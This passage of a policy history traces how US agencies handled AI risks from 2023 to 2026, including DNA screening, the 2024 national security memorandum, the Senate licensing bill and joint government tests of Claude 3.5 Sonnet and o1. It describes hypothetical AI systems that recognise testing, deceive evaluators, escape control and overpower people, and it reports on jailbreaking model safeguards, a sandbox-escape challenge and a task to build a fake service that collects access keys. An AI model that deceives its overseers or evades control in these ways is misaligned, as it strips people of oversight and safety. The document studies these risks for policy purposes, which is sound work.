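This list comes mainly from FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. The proposal for testing before release could have applied equally well to loss of control, because it did not depend on the type of danger. The other proposals would have done little to reduce that risk.

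None of this was binding. Biden had asked for recommendations on regulating the models, but Callahan told Nover that the office was not initially seeking new powers or regulations. Export controls, criminal law and the companies' voluntary promises gave the government enough to work with for the time being.

The office recommended adding AI to the implementation plan of the National Biodefense Strategy and to three existing national security memorandums. In *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (Nextgov, 2024), a spokesperson said the office would work through existing coordination groups and build AI into its regular threat assessments and its purchasing for state and local governments. Allison's theory would predict such small changes to familiar routines. An official writing about loss of control would have found much less existing policy to amend,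 apart perhaps from the catastrophic risk assessment that Congress had ordered in 2022.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA by mail. A malicious customer might order the gene for a toxin, and scientists can rebuild some viruses from their genetic code alone. In screening, the manufacturer compares each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and checks who is buying.

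The idea of nucleic acid screening was much older than the worry about chatbots. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that researchers had made poliovirus from synthetic pieces by 2002, and that companies then began to develop safeguards. HHS issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023. Most manufacturers already screened through an industry consortium, but CSET pointed out that nobody could force the rest to. Experts had been asking for a mandatory system for nearly two decades.

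The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on April 29, 2024, two days after the order's 180-day deadline. Agencies would require the researchers they funded to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from manufacturers that followed the framework. Manufacturers had to screen every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and stricter rules were due in October 2026. In September 2024 the office gave researchers until April 2025 to comply and specified that manufacturers should check the identity of every customer.

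The framework relied on federal grants, so it did not cover private buyers without federal funding. CSET recognized that this would leave out a lone attacker. Manufacturers also attested to their own compliance.

This task continued after President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That May, Trump signed an order on biological research that told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, describes it as stronger because NIST will test the screening systems and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. It takes full effect in October 2027 and still exempts buyers without federal money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity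 Issues* (2026), the duties fall on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI model developers.

Having agencies may not be the only reason biology did well in the order. It also had a specific proposal, DNA screening, that specialists had refined for years and officials could attach to an order about AI. No measure for loss of control was as mature in 2023. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the agencies had helped develop the DNA screening proposal.

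### The National Academies study

The study that Defense sponsored came out in March 2025, after the revocation. The committee examined AI tools built for biology, such as programs that predict the shape of proteins, and asked how much these tools added to what an attacker could already do. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) divides the danger into three cases:

- Toxins and other simple molecules. The tools of the time could design these, but an attack would probably do local harm and not start an epidemic.
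- Changes that make an existing pathogen more dangerous. The tools could model a few relevant features, but the data were too thin for much more.
- A completely new virus. No available tool could design one, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train a tool to do so.

In every case, someone still had to physically produce the organism or molecule, and AI did not necessarily make that easier. The findings cover the tools of early 2025.

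The committee thought the best early warning would be the appearance of new data, since a tool for designing viruses would need data that did not yet exist. It therefore recommended that the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up soon after the order, develop an "if-then" strategy. For instance, if researchers assembled reliable data linking viral sequences to disease severity, officials would test whether AI models could use the data to design more harmful viruses.

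This fairly calm assessment bears on whether the federal emphasis on biology simply followed the evidence. The committee found a risk specific enough to monitor, but it did not find that AI tools had made a pandemic weapon easy to build. It could address its recommendations to Defense, HHS, Agriculture, Energy and Homeland Security, which all had related programs. Section 4 of the order did not commission a comparable study of AI systems that evade control, so officials had no equivalent assessment of that risk from this process.

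### The Commerce reporting rule

Commerce began a mandatory survey of companies on January 26, 2024, two days before its deadline. In September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, best known for export controls, proposed a permanent reporting system in a Federal Register notice, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would notify the bureau every quarter if they were training a model above the threshold, or planned to within six months, and would have 30 days to answer its questions. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters. The 10²⁶ threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use".

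The bureau justified the rule as a way to prepare the defense industry. It reasoned that military equipment that relied on AI might behave unpredictably and cause dangerous accidents, so the government needed to know how developers had tested their models. This concern is close to loss of control, but it is about faulty products rather than systems that resist correction.

The explanation accompanying the rule repeated the order's four testing subjects, including self-replication, but the proposed regulation did not. It required the bureau to ask about "relevant AI red-team testing" and other safety information, so whoever wrote the questions could choose the subjects. The department's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), gave only cyberattacks and CBRN weapons as examples of dangerous capabilities. The bureau left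 models trained mainly on biological data to a separate survey.

Chaudhry (2024), commenting for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, asked for broader reports that would give a more accurate picture of companies' testing and safety practices, and for a confidential channel for employees to report concerns. AGORA (2024), an archive of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as neither enacted nor finalized. Commerce had not completed it when Trump revoked the order, which provided part of the rule's authority.

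### Did the general tasks cover loss of control?

A defender of the order could reply that the count is unfair because loss of control belonged in the general tasks. Parts of the text support this. The order's definition of red-teaming includes the search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which would cover a model that deceives its testers. NIST's guidelines had to address the safety of dual-use foundation models, which the order defined partly by the evasion of human control. The companies' reports had to include tests for self-replication.

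The infrastructure tasks also offer some support. Homeland Security's 2024 guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure covered attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation, according to *DHS Publishes Guidelines and Report to Secure Critical Infrastructure*, a notice from the cybersecurity research network SoS-VO. If an AI system at a power company departed from its purpose, that could count as a design failure. But the guidelines can't do much about a model that has already copied itself outside the company's network.

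Executive Order 14110 allowed departments to work on loss of control, but this does not mean that any of them had to. NIST could have written a benchmark for deception without further permission, and Commerce could have asked every company about self-replication. But NIST would also have met the order's requirements by writing benchmarks only for cybersecurity and biosecurity. By contrast, the order required the secretary of homeland security to send the president a report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

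The five general tasks also applied to CBRN weapons, including biological misuse. Counting them for both risks would give fifteen tasks for CBRN weapons and five for loss of control. Biology would still have its own deadlines, its own reports and a lead official for each product.

The drafters may have had good reasons for giving loss of control less attention than other risks. It still lacked accepted tests, and a report due within 180 days needs someone capable of writing it. The order also relied on work that departments could already do, as in its instruction to Energy to use existing solutions where possible, and this favored the risks they knew. These reasons do not explain why the order didn't require even a preliminary study of loss of control, which would have needed neither a finished test nor a new agency. The National Academies could have convened specialists on it as readily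 as on biology.

The order gave Biden's national security staff and a deputy chief of staff 270 days to draft a memorandum on AI and national security. They had to cover the government's own use of AI and adversaries' use of it, but could also assign further work, including testing models for dangers that the order's other tasks did not cover.

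## 2024: a memorandum that divided up AI testing, and studies that found gaps

President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on October 24, 2024, almost a year after the order that called for it. Much of it concerns how to keep the American lead in AI and use the technology in defense and intelligence. Section 3.3 divides the testing of frontier models among agencies, and its list of risks includes "system autonomy", the official category closest to loss of control. Researchers working for or close to the government examined loss of control more directly that year, while a group of senators proposed a federal overseer for frontier models but left out loss of control.

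### Who tests what

The memorandum gave the Commerce Department the broadest role. Its AI Safety Institute became the government's main contact for AI developers and was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before release. Biden listed cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy as risks to test for, and allowed for others. Nuclear risk went to the Energy Department. A senior official called the memorandum "a formal charter" for the institute, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization.

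The institute had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests had to assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the development of other models with these abilities.

The institute had the same 180 days to write guidance for developers, but the suggested topics were narrower. They included how to measure whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or automate cyberattacks, and how to prevent misuse. Autonomy was not among them, though the institute could have added it. If a model's abilities turned out to be dangerous, the institute was to tell the developer and pass on any recommendations. Section 3.3 does not cover a developer who ignores the advice or can no longer control the model.

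The memorandum assigned classified testing to other agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and helps protect the government's secret networks, had 120 days to develop tests of how much AI models could aid cyberattacks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, had the same deadline to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks. It then had to complete its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model, and to test the model roughly as supplied and, where appropriate, with changes that might make it more capable.

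Biden did not put a single agency in charge of testing for chemical and biological risks. Energy, Homeland Security and the institute, in consultation with Defense, had 210 days to write a roadmap for classified tests. They had to consider how to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development. Homeland Security would supply information about threats and advise on whether proposed tests were feasible. Energy had 270 days to start a pilot project with facilities for running the tests.

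| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests | Deadlines for the classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Commerce | NSA | Testing capability in 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy | Energy | Testing capability in 120 days, first evaluation in 180, yearly assessments from 270 |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce | Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce jointly, consulting Defense | Roadmap in 210 days, pilot project in 270 |
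| System autonomy | Commerce | No agency | None |

In October 2024, the president told a specific office to test AI for autonomy. This partly met the first condition for owning a risk, which is having a legal duty to address it. But the duty covered only voluntary tests, not emergencies.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. Energy's nuclear tests rely on restricted data, and a realistic test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may draw on classified intelligence. Checking whether a model deceives its operators or copies itself to another computer doesn't require classified information, so Commerce could do much of this work without a partner that has access to it. The memorandum also has a classified annex, which may contain instructions on autonomy.

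The public text is still much more detailed about biology than about autonomy. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) lists ten provisions of section 3.3 that bear on biosecurity, seven of them in a clause written only for chemical and biological risks. They include screening DNA orders and standards for publishing biological models. Two provisions in the section mention autonomy, each in a sentence that also covers other risks.

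"System autonomy" is also a loose term, and section 3.3 does not define it. Like the 2023 order's phrase about evading human control, it could describe a model obeying a criminal as well as one escaping its operators. The NSA's tests would not resolve this ambiguity, because they measure what AI systems could do for attackers "if misused".

Another clause directed eight agencies, including Defense, Energy and the NSA, to prioritize AI safety research. The suggested subjects included interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which could help people notice when a system is deceiving them. The clause has no lead agency or deadline.

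The administration had firmer rules for its own use of AI. According to a CSIS summary, a companion framework prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The framework deferred to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. These rules keep people in charge of government systems but do not apply to commercial models.

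The earliest fixed deadline in section 3.3 was February 21, 2025, for the NSA and the Department of Energy. Biden left office on January 20, so the next administration would have to carry out the plan for dividing up testing. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), Hamza Chaudhry welcomed the AI Safety Institute's new role but called for mandatory requirements, and asked that the plan become policy whoever won the coming election.

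### The report that the State Department paid for

The State Department had taken an interest in the subject before most of Washington. In autumn 2022 it commissioned Gladstone AI to assess the risks from what the firm called "weaponized and misaligned AI" (quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*). Gladstone was a four-person firm about a year old, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*.

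Harris, Harris and Beall's *Defense in Depth* (2024) treats weaponization and loss of control as the two catastrophic risks of advanced AI. It defines loss of control as a future system becoming so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain it. The work took thirteen months and drew on conversations with more than 200 people in governments, cloud companies, safety organizations and AI laboratories.

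Harris and colleagues made several proposals that would have supplied what a responsible agency needs. In the short term, the executive branch would set up an observatory to follow AI developments and an interagency task force to oversee temporary safeguards. Officials would agree on warning signs and write contingency plans for specific scenarios. Congress would then create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to license AI development, and would define emergency powers for fast-moving incidents. Harris and colleagues accepted that existing offices could take on some of these functions.

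TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* brought the Gladstone report wide attention in March 2024. In *On the Gladstone Report*, Mowshowitz (2024), a writer on AI who already shared most of the report's conclusions, doubted that it would persuade an informed skeptic. He pointed out that its case on loss of control rested on theory. Its alarming accounts from inside the laboratories, such as one of staff testing newly enhanced autonomous agents without any monitoring, came from a handful of the 200 people, and readers could not tell how many of the others agreed.

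One table in the report put training runs above 10²⁵ operations in a category too dangerous to allow for now. An outside estimate put GPT-4, which had been on sale for a year, at about twice that. One co-author replied to Mowshowitz that the figures were only examples of how a regulator might calculate thresholds.

Mowshowitz also remarked that much of the difficulty in getting this far had been finding some department to claim some responsibility. He gave no details, so the remark is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the State Department paying for a study of loss of control without accepting the problem as its own. The department conducts foreign policy and has no authority over how American companies train models, and a notice on the report's front page states that the report does not reflect the department's views.

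### Rehearsing three emergencies

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked how the government would find out about an AI emergency and what it could do. For each of three threats, they wrote a plausible scenario, listed ways officials might detect, prevent or respond to the threat, and looked for gaps. They took inspiration from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, whose planners ask which threats would be hardest to manage and what the country would need to manage them.

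- Loss of control. A company uses an AI system to automate its own AI research, which speeds up about tenfold. The system can tell when people are testing it, and evaluators admit that they could not detect a lie. Managers fear their competitors and press on, until few researchers understand the experiments and the system has enough resources to overpower people. The government's first task would be to halt development, secure the model's weights and assemble experts, all within 48 hours. But the company might not have to report the danger. Executive Order 14110 required it to disclose formal safety tests, and a researcher who noticed something alarming in the middle of development would not have triggered that duty.
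- Stolen weights. A foreign government steals a powerful model, probably with an insider's help, and uses it to build stronger ones without proper safeguards. Intelligence agencies might notice the plot beforehand. After the theft there is little they can do, so the gaps that matter are the companies' weak security and their limited contact with those agencies.
- A biological weapon. A company publishes the weights of a model that can help people design and make pathogens, trusting its safeguards, and within months somebody finds a cheap way around them. Employees could have warned officials, but no dedicated hotline existed, and nobody had the job of approving the release of a model's weights.

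One gap is especially relevant to loss of control. Wasil and colleagues imagine a government employee who hears that an AI system has begun to speed up AI research. The employee may not know whom to tell, and a senior official may not see why this is a matter of national security, although almost anyone would see why a new pathogen is.

The stories also contain assumptions about the government. In the biological story, about 20 scientists at the AI Safety Institute study chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and security officials have had several briefings. In the loss-of-control story, officials have heard that AI progress might suddenly accelerate, but they rank the danger below China and AI-enabled weapons. These details are invented, but they probably reflect how the four authors saw Washington in mid-2024. Even the well-briefed officials in the biological story don't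 know how to intervene.

Wasil and colleagues recommended regular interviews with AI companies' staff, resident inspectors like those at nuclear power plants, emergency drills, and a clearer division of responsibility among agencies. They also proposed an office for AI emergencies, modeled on the White House office for pandemic preparedness that Congress created after COVID-19. Their argument depends on several disputed assumptions, including that developers may be unable to control the goals of AI agents. They conceded that their particular AI takeover scenario "seems quite unlikely", but argued that emergency planners routinely prepare for plausible events without waiting for certainty.

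### RAND's assessment for Homeland Security

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) was more cautious. The Department of Homeland Security had asked RAND for the study to meet a requirement in the catastrophic risk law of December 2022. It covers six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The law does not name AI, so its inclusion is a sign that officials had begun to take it seriously. The report came out in October 2024, about ten months after the law's deadline for reporting to Congress.

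According to Willis and colleagues, AI could amplify other catastrophes, destabilize society or lead to "human disempowerment", in which people lose their say over the future. They judged the likelihood deeply uncertain and found little empirical evidence or rigorous modeling of the risk. They listed ways to reduce the danger, such as human oversight of important decisions, monitoring after release, the ability to roll back a system, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist.

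For response and recovery, however, their table of options has "not applicable" under AI, because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. AI is the only one of the six hazards with no response options. They knew of no credible way to prevent a supervolcano from erupting, but still recommended coordinating observations and warnings. For pandemics they listed faster development of treatments, better public communication, evacuations and recovery plans.

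Poor evidence does not fully explain this difference. Willis and colleagues also found little evidence on the risk of a pandemic from an engineered pathogen or a laboratory accident, yet doctors can prepare for an outbreak whatever its origin. Nobody had a similarly general response to an AI system out of control, although shutting down computers and isolating networks would be obvious first steps. Planning was possible despite the uncertainty, as Somani and colleagues, also at RAND, showed a year later with their study of emergency response to loss of control.

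Researchers disagree about when governments should plan for loss of control. Willis and colleagues at RAND advised the United States to develop plans once a risk assessment is backed by adequate evidence, while adapting its planning to uncertainties that nobody can resolve. A Homeland Security official could easily take the first half of that advice as a reason to put off planning for loss of control. Wasil and colleagues see delay as the main danger because they think the best time to intervene is before AI research begins to accelerate. The RAND approach keeps a department from wasting money on imaginary emergencies, but applied strictly, it would leave a new danger without a plan until an incident supplied the evidence.

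### The Senate framework

On April 16, 2024, the Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King released a framework for AI regulation. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Reed's office called it the first congressional framework to deal only with the extreme risks of advanced AI. Developers of future models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would notify a federal overseer before training, build in safeguards and obtain a license before release.

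The framework covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats but not loss of control, and the overseer could consider only those four threats when deciding on a license. The overseer would report to Congress on unforeseen challenges and new risks, which left a way to add loss of control later.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards smarter-than-human AI as a possible threat to humanity's existence, responded to the omission in a letter of May 17. MIRI (2024) called the framework "an excellent first step" but asked the senators to require tests for risks from "model autonomy". OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily promised to test for these risks. MIRI also wanted tests during development, since a model that acts against its developer's wishes could do harm during training or internal use, before any license was needed.

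MIRI admitted that such tests are difficult. To test for misuse, specialists choose the most dangerous actions and check whether the model, or a non-expert working with it, can perform them. A test for autonomy has to determine everything the model can do, which nobody knew how to measure. The senators argued in their letter that this difficulty called for more research before AI advanced further.

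### Choosing an overseer

The senators offered four possible homes for the overseer and a short case for each. The objections below come mostly from other evidence.

- An interagency committee, modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. It could use the specialists each department already employed. But the biodefense steering committee had lacked a clear way to make joint decisions. A committee is also a poor home for a risk that none of its members considers its own.
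- The Commerce Department. It had scientists at NIST and, in the Bureau of Industry and Security, people used to enforcing export controls. Companies cooperated with NIST voluntarily, though, and might be less open with an office that could refuse them a license.
- The Energy Department, with its powerful computers, national laboratories and long experience of keeping secrets. Its nuclear background would suit the weapons risks. It might also encourage the department to treat every AI danger as a weapons problem.
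- A new agency. The senators' reason was that frontier models pose new risks that do not fit neatly into any existing agency's territory. Harris and colleagues favored this option too, and Wilson's cases of agencies resisting unfamiliar tasks support it. It would need a law, a budget and time to hire. Mowshowitz, who supported regulation, thought the best argument against it was that governments usually implement rules badly, and that large companies may learn to turn a regulator to their advantage.

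The case for a new agency is stronger for loss of control than for the biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats the senators chose, because those threats all had departments. Two years later, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* to compare such options, because their effects on catastrophic harms, including loss of human control, were still uncertain.

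### The bill of December 2024

The four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, chose the Commerce Department. Their *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, introduced on December 19, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there under a Senate-confirmed official. The bill kept part of the committee idea by having eight other agencies and offices each lend at least one employee. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, compared the new office's reviews to those of CFIUS.

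This would have been a strong agency. The US Senate bill authorized $50 million and let the office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. Developers would have had to evaluate their most advanced models before release and submit the results. The office could have taken up to 90 days to review a model and could have prohibited its release. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison. The office would have met four of the six conditions by having a legal duty, staff, tests and regular reports to Congress, and it would have had money if Congress appropriated it.

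All of this applied to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Under the US Senate bill, the office "may not require" developers to use its evaluations to test for any others. The bill's definition of red-teaming repeated the 2023 order's phrase about "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but tied it to the same five risks. The office also had to establish a person's baseline ability to create such a threat without an advanced AI model, then judge how much the model added. This method assumed a human attacker, and it is unclear how it would apply when the danger comes from the model itself.

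The timing of the reviews would also have been a problem. They would have come before "deployment", which the bill defined as giving people outside the company access to the model. In the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, the trouble begins when the company's own researchers use the system, so it can happen without a release.

Two provisions might still have covered loss-of-control risk. A test for cyber risks could have revealed that a model could break out of a secure computer, whoever was directing it. The office would also have had to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" at least every two years, starting within three years of enactment. MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, a post for a group that supported the bill, described it as protection against both "misuse and misalignment", but the bill's text offers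 little support for the claim about misalignment.

The bill's limits may reflect whose warnings persuaded its sponsors. Its findings cite warnings about weapons from the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence agencies, a national commission on AI, the National Counterterrorism Center, CISA, and officials at the Energy Department and one of its laboratories. Most of these bodies work on weapons, terrorism or hacking, and senators who rely on agencies for evidence will hear most about the risks that agencies already handle. Politics may also have played a part, since in late 2024 a bill about terrorists and hostile states was probably easier for both parties to support than one about AI systems that resist control.

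The sponsors introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* two weeks before that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, and AGORA lists the bill as defunct. At the start of 2025, the AI Safety Institute's testing role depended on presidential instructions and the companies' willingness to take part.

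## 2023 to 2025: what was tested, and by whom

When the October 2024 memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for testing frontier models, the institute was about a year old and had published no results. By Christmas, it and its British counterpart had reported on how well two leading models handled laboratory biology, hacking and programming. Neither report covered whether a model would deceive the people running it or resist being shut down. AI companies and two small private organizations did most of the testing for these behaviors, and the British government did some.

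### A new institute at NIST

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 (NIST timeline, 2024), and the Commerce Department placed it inside NIST. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House, where she had helped write the 2023 executive order on AI. In a public interview transcribed in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), Kelly described the institute as a "nimble startup" inside government that would combine testing, guidance and research, and stressed that it was not a regulator.

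NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, from April 2024, named Paul Christiano, who knew the loss-of-control problem well, as the institute's head of AI safety. FedScoop reported that he had run the OpenAI team that worked on making language models do what people intend, and had then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. At the institute, he was to concentrate on national security risks, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Commerce Secretary Announces Key Additions to US AI Safety Institute Leadership*.

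Kelly spoke more concretely about biology. She told CSIS that the institute could draw on Homeland Security, HHS and Energy for expertise on biological risks, and on the defense and intelligence agencies for expertise on cyberattacks. The institute's consortium of 280 companies, universities and other organizations had just formed task forces, and she mentioned ones on biosecurity, safeguards, and the use of NIST's risk management framework.

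On August 29, 2024, the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to their major new models before and after release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would also work closely with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* quotes a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saying that the UK institute had already tested an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. In the autumn, the US, UK and Singapore institutes did a practice run on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, using general academic tests. They knew two of the three tests were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones, but NIST says the aim was to learn how to test jointly.

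### How the two institutes tested Claude and o1

The first joint report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), came out in November 2024 and covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on October 22. It examined the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. The second report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), appeared in December and examined OpenAI's o1 in the same three areas of ability. The institutes received a version of o1 that lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public one.

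Each institute ran its own tests during a limited period before release. Staff tried the tests on a set of practice tasks, fixed problems that were holding the model back, and then ran the full set. In many tests the model worked as an agent:

1. The testing software sends the model a task and a list of tools it can use.
2. The model proposes an action, such as a command to type.
3. The software runs the command on an isolated computer and returns the result.
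4. The cycle repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

For hacking tasks, the institutes mostly reported a "Pass@10" score, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in ten attempts. This score suits tasks where the user can easily see whether an attempt worked and can try again.

The American institute tested biology skills with LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. It ran five of the eight categories, including questions on DNA sequences, the steps of gene cloning and errors in laboratory procedures. Experts with doctoral-level training had answered the same kinds of question. On sequence and cloning questions, where the experts could use outside tools, the institute gave the models software for analyzing DNA.

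With those tools, Claude did slightly better than the experts on DNA sequences, about as well on reading tables, and clearly worse on the other three categories. The results for o1 were similar, except that it did slightly worse than the experts on DNA sequences. It matched the experts on cloning when the testers used its most frequent answer from 20 attempts.

The institute also checked whether models were exploiting the multiple-choice format. It rewrote some DNA questions so that o1 had to produce the answer itself, and scores generally fell. Some of the new errors were small, such as answering 380 instead of 379.

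These tests covered ordinary biology. The institutes state that their published questions about Claude did not cover knowledge of biological weapons. The British institute did not publish its biology results for either model. In the o1 report, the American institute wrote that it was still uncertain how the model's abilities would translate into real risk. It thought a better test would be to watch people attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help.

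**Cyberattacks.** Both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, which require the model to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. The British institute used 47, and kept 32 of them private so that models were less likely to have seen them in training. Specialists graded the difficulty from "technical non-expert" upward. The American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional competitions. For o1, experts from CISA and the NSA also read transcripts of the attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the model might do in practice.

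**Safeguards.** The testers tried to get around the training that makes Claude refuse harmful requests. Using variants of publicly known tricks, the American testers got it to comply with most harmful requests in every category they tried. The British testers found that attacks on the previous version still worked unchanged. They concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, which was also true of other public models.

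**Software and AI development.** The American institute gave the models nine tasks from a public set called MLAgentBench. In each, the agent has to improve a machine learning program, for example one that identifies sea animals in photographs. The institute put all the tasks on one scale:

score = (agent's result − starting result) / (best human result − starting result)

Scores below 0 count as 0, scores above 1 count as 1, and an agent that submits nothing gets 0. The British used 14 groups of tasks, which take a human expert between about five minutes and 20 hours. They adapted just over half of these from METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks by themselves.

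| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, non-expert level (UK, Pass@10) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK, Pass@10) | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Hacking, Cybench (US, Pass@10) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Improving machine learning programs (US) | 57% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
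| Machine learning (UK) | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The two models' scores are not directly comparable. In the machine learning tasks, for instance, the institute gave Claude five attempts of up to 60 messages each and o1 ten attempts of up to 100. The early o1 also had trouble using tools, and the testers only partly worked around this, so its scores probably understate what a better-adapted version could do.

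Some differences within a single report are also small enough to be due to chance. Claude's 57% has a standard error of about 7 points, and its predecessor's 46% has a standard error of about 5. If the errors are independent, the 11-point gap has a standard error of √(7² + 5²), or about 9 points. The institute did not consider the improvement statistically significant.

Both reports open with a warning not to treat the results as a verdict on whether a model is safe to release. The testers spent far less on each task than it would cost to hire a person for it, so someone with more time and money might get better results from the same model.

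### Why the software tests say little about control

The memorandum had told the institute to test for "system autonomy", and the software and AI development tests came closest to doing so. The institutes gave two other reasons for running these tests. They said AI progress was so fast that it made safety research difficult, and they wanted to measure how much models could speed up that progress. They also said a model that was poor at hacking might help build another that was good at it. In explaining the tests, neither institute mentioned an AI system acting against its operators.

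The tests bear on loss of control because the emergency that Wasil and colleagues imagined starts when a company hands its AI research to an AI system. Claude and o1 were nowhere near able to take over AI research in late 2024. Claude fixed a faulty training run, which takes an expert one or two hours, in 10% of attempts. It never wrote an efficient program for removing duplicates from a large dataset, which takes an expert about six hours. The British testers noticed that it tended to try the first reasonable idea, without measuring anything or checking its program on a small sample. Low scores on tasks like these are some reassurance that a model could not run a research program by itself.

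High scores would be much harder to interpret, because a model can be very capable without being inclined to disobey. Every agent in these tests was doing what the testers had asked, with no reason to disobey and nobody to deceive. To learn about loss of control, testers would also need to know what a model does when its instructions conflict with another goal it has been trained or told to pursue, and whether people would notice.

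A few of the British tasks came closer to testing for loss of control. One hacking challenge required the model to break out of a restricted area of a computer. One software task was to build a fake copy of an AI company's service that would collect users' access keys, an ability that might help a runaway system obtain computing power. Claude succeeded in 20% of attempts and its predecessor in 50%, though both made very few attempts. The institutes also proposed future tests of whether a malicious system could persist inside a network, spread through it and avoid detection. They listed this under cyberattacks, as something that would help a human attacker.

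### The government's help with biology

On November 20, 2024, the day after the Claude report, the institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to coordinate testing across the government. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members. The institute chaired the taskforce, and the other members were the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced in December that it was one of the ten laboratories (PNNL, 2024).

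The members would lend experts and facilities, develop tests together, and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The announcement lists the subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities, "and more", but does not mention autonomy. The taskforce could have added autonomy, which was assigned to the institute that chaired it. But in the listed areas, at least one other department already employed specialists who could recognize a dangerous result. For autonomy, the institute had only its own staff and whatever it could learn from outside government. The taskforce survived the change of administration, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

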